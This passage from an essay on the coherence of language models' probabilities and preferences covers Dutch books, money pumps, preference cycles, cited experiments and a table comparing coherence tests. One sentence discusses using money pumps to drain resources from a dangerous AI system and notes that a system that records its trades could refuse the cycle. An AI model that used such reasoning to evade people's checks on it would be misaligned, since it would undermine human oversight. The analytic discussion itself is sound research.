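Each hypothesis is coherent. If we ask about A in one session and B in another, the most likely answers are 30% and 40%. But two hypotheses with a combined weight of 60% both assign 30% to "A or B", so that is the most likely answer in a third session. With tickets that pay $100, the model then buys A for $30 and B for $40, sells "A or B" for $30, and loses $40 whatever happens.

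Preferences can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model gives 40% probability to the ranking A > B > C and 20% each to B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. Then it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with 60% probability.

These examples show that a next-word predictor can be incoherent, but the claim that it must be incoherent depends on further assumptions. The first hypothesis has a weight below one half. If its weight were 60%, it would determine all three answers, and they would be coherent. The model could also average the hypotheses, as Goldstein says a person should, and answer 21%, 25% and 46%. Goldstein replies that training discourages a model from being nearly certain of one number, because its training text contains many different answers and the training method penalises extreme predictions.

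The experiment by Andrews and Sarkar casts doubt on this reply. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of questions, so one number was usually much more likely than the others. Its small contradictions probably have some other source.

For preferences, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers a different way to interpret word probabilities. If each option has a fixed utility and options with higher utility are more likely, the likeliest choices never form a cycle, however uncertain the model is. One can test whether a model behaves this way across different questions. The low rate of cycles in the largest models suggests that they mostly do, but several rankings predict choices better than one, which partly supports Goldstein.

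A model that picks its answers at random is easier to exploit, because a trader can offer it the same swap in both directions and collect a small fee each time it accepts.

Goldstein accepts that the argument does not apply within one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers and fit the next one to them. Andrews and Sarkar likewise found near-zero incoherence when they asked all 14 questions together. This limit also weakens Goldstein's suggestion that people could use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system, because a system that keeps a record of its trades can refuse to complete the cycle.

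### How the scores differ from the trader criterion

Andrews notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the logical induction criterion rests on the same principle as the Dutch book score. The tests differ in who trades, what the trader can compute and how long the trading lasts:

| Test | Trader | Computation | What settles the trades | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage on related questions | Best bettor on one small group | A formula or numerical search | Nothing, since the profit is the same in every outcome | One |
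| Best bets against a whole set | Best bettor on all listed events | A linear program | Nothing, since every possible outcome gives a profit | One |
| Money pump index | Someone who knows every purchase and price | A search for cycles | Market prices | Once around each cycle |
| Afriat's index | None | Repeated checks for contradictions | Nothing | One set of purchases |
| Rate of preference cycles | None | A count of sampled cycles | Nothing | One set of choices |
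| Logical induction criterion | Every efficiently computable trader | Polynomial time in the day number | The deductive process | Unlimited |

The linear program runs in polynomial time in the number of possible outcomes, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of claims, as it does in prediction markets on combinations of events. For example, if each day's stock return can fall into one of four ranges, four days of returns have 256 possible outcomes.

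The significance of a small score also depends on the number of rounds. Suppose a model has fixed weights and no memory of earlier sessions, and always gives the same answers. A trader who can take 0.2 cents from it today can do so every day, so the model fails the logical induction criterion, as does one that loses 20 cents a day. An engineer would still care about the difference, especially if the model will make only a few hundred such forecasts.

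A model can score zero on both arbitrage measures and still be exploitable. Suppose it gives every storm a 30% chance of causing a power cut and a 70% chance of not causing one, but 60% of storms cause one. Both scores are zero because the two probabilities add up to 100%. A trader who has seen past outcomes can still profit for as long as the pattern lasts, by staking a small part of its money each time on 30-cent tickets that pay $1 if there is a power cut. The logical induction criterion covers such traders because it lets them learn from settled bets, whereas the arbitrage scores don't take outcomes into account.
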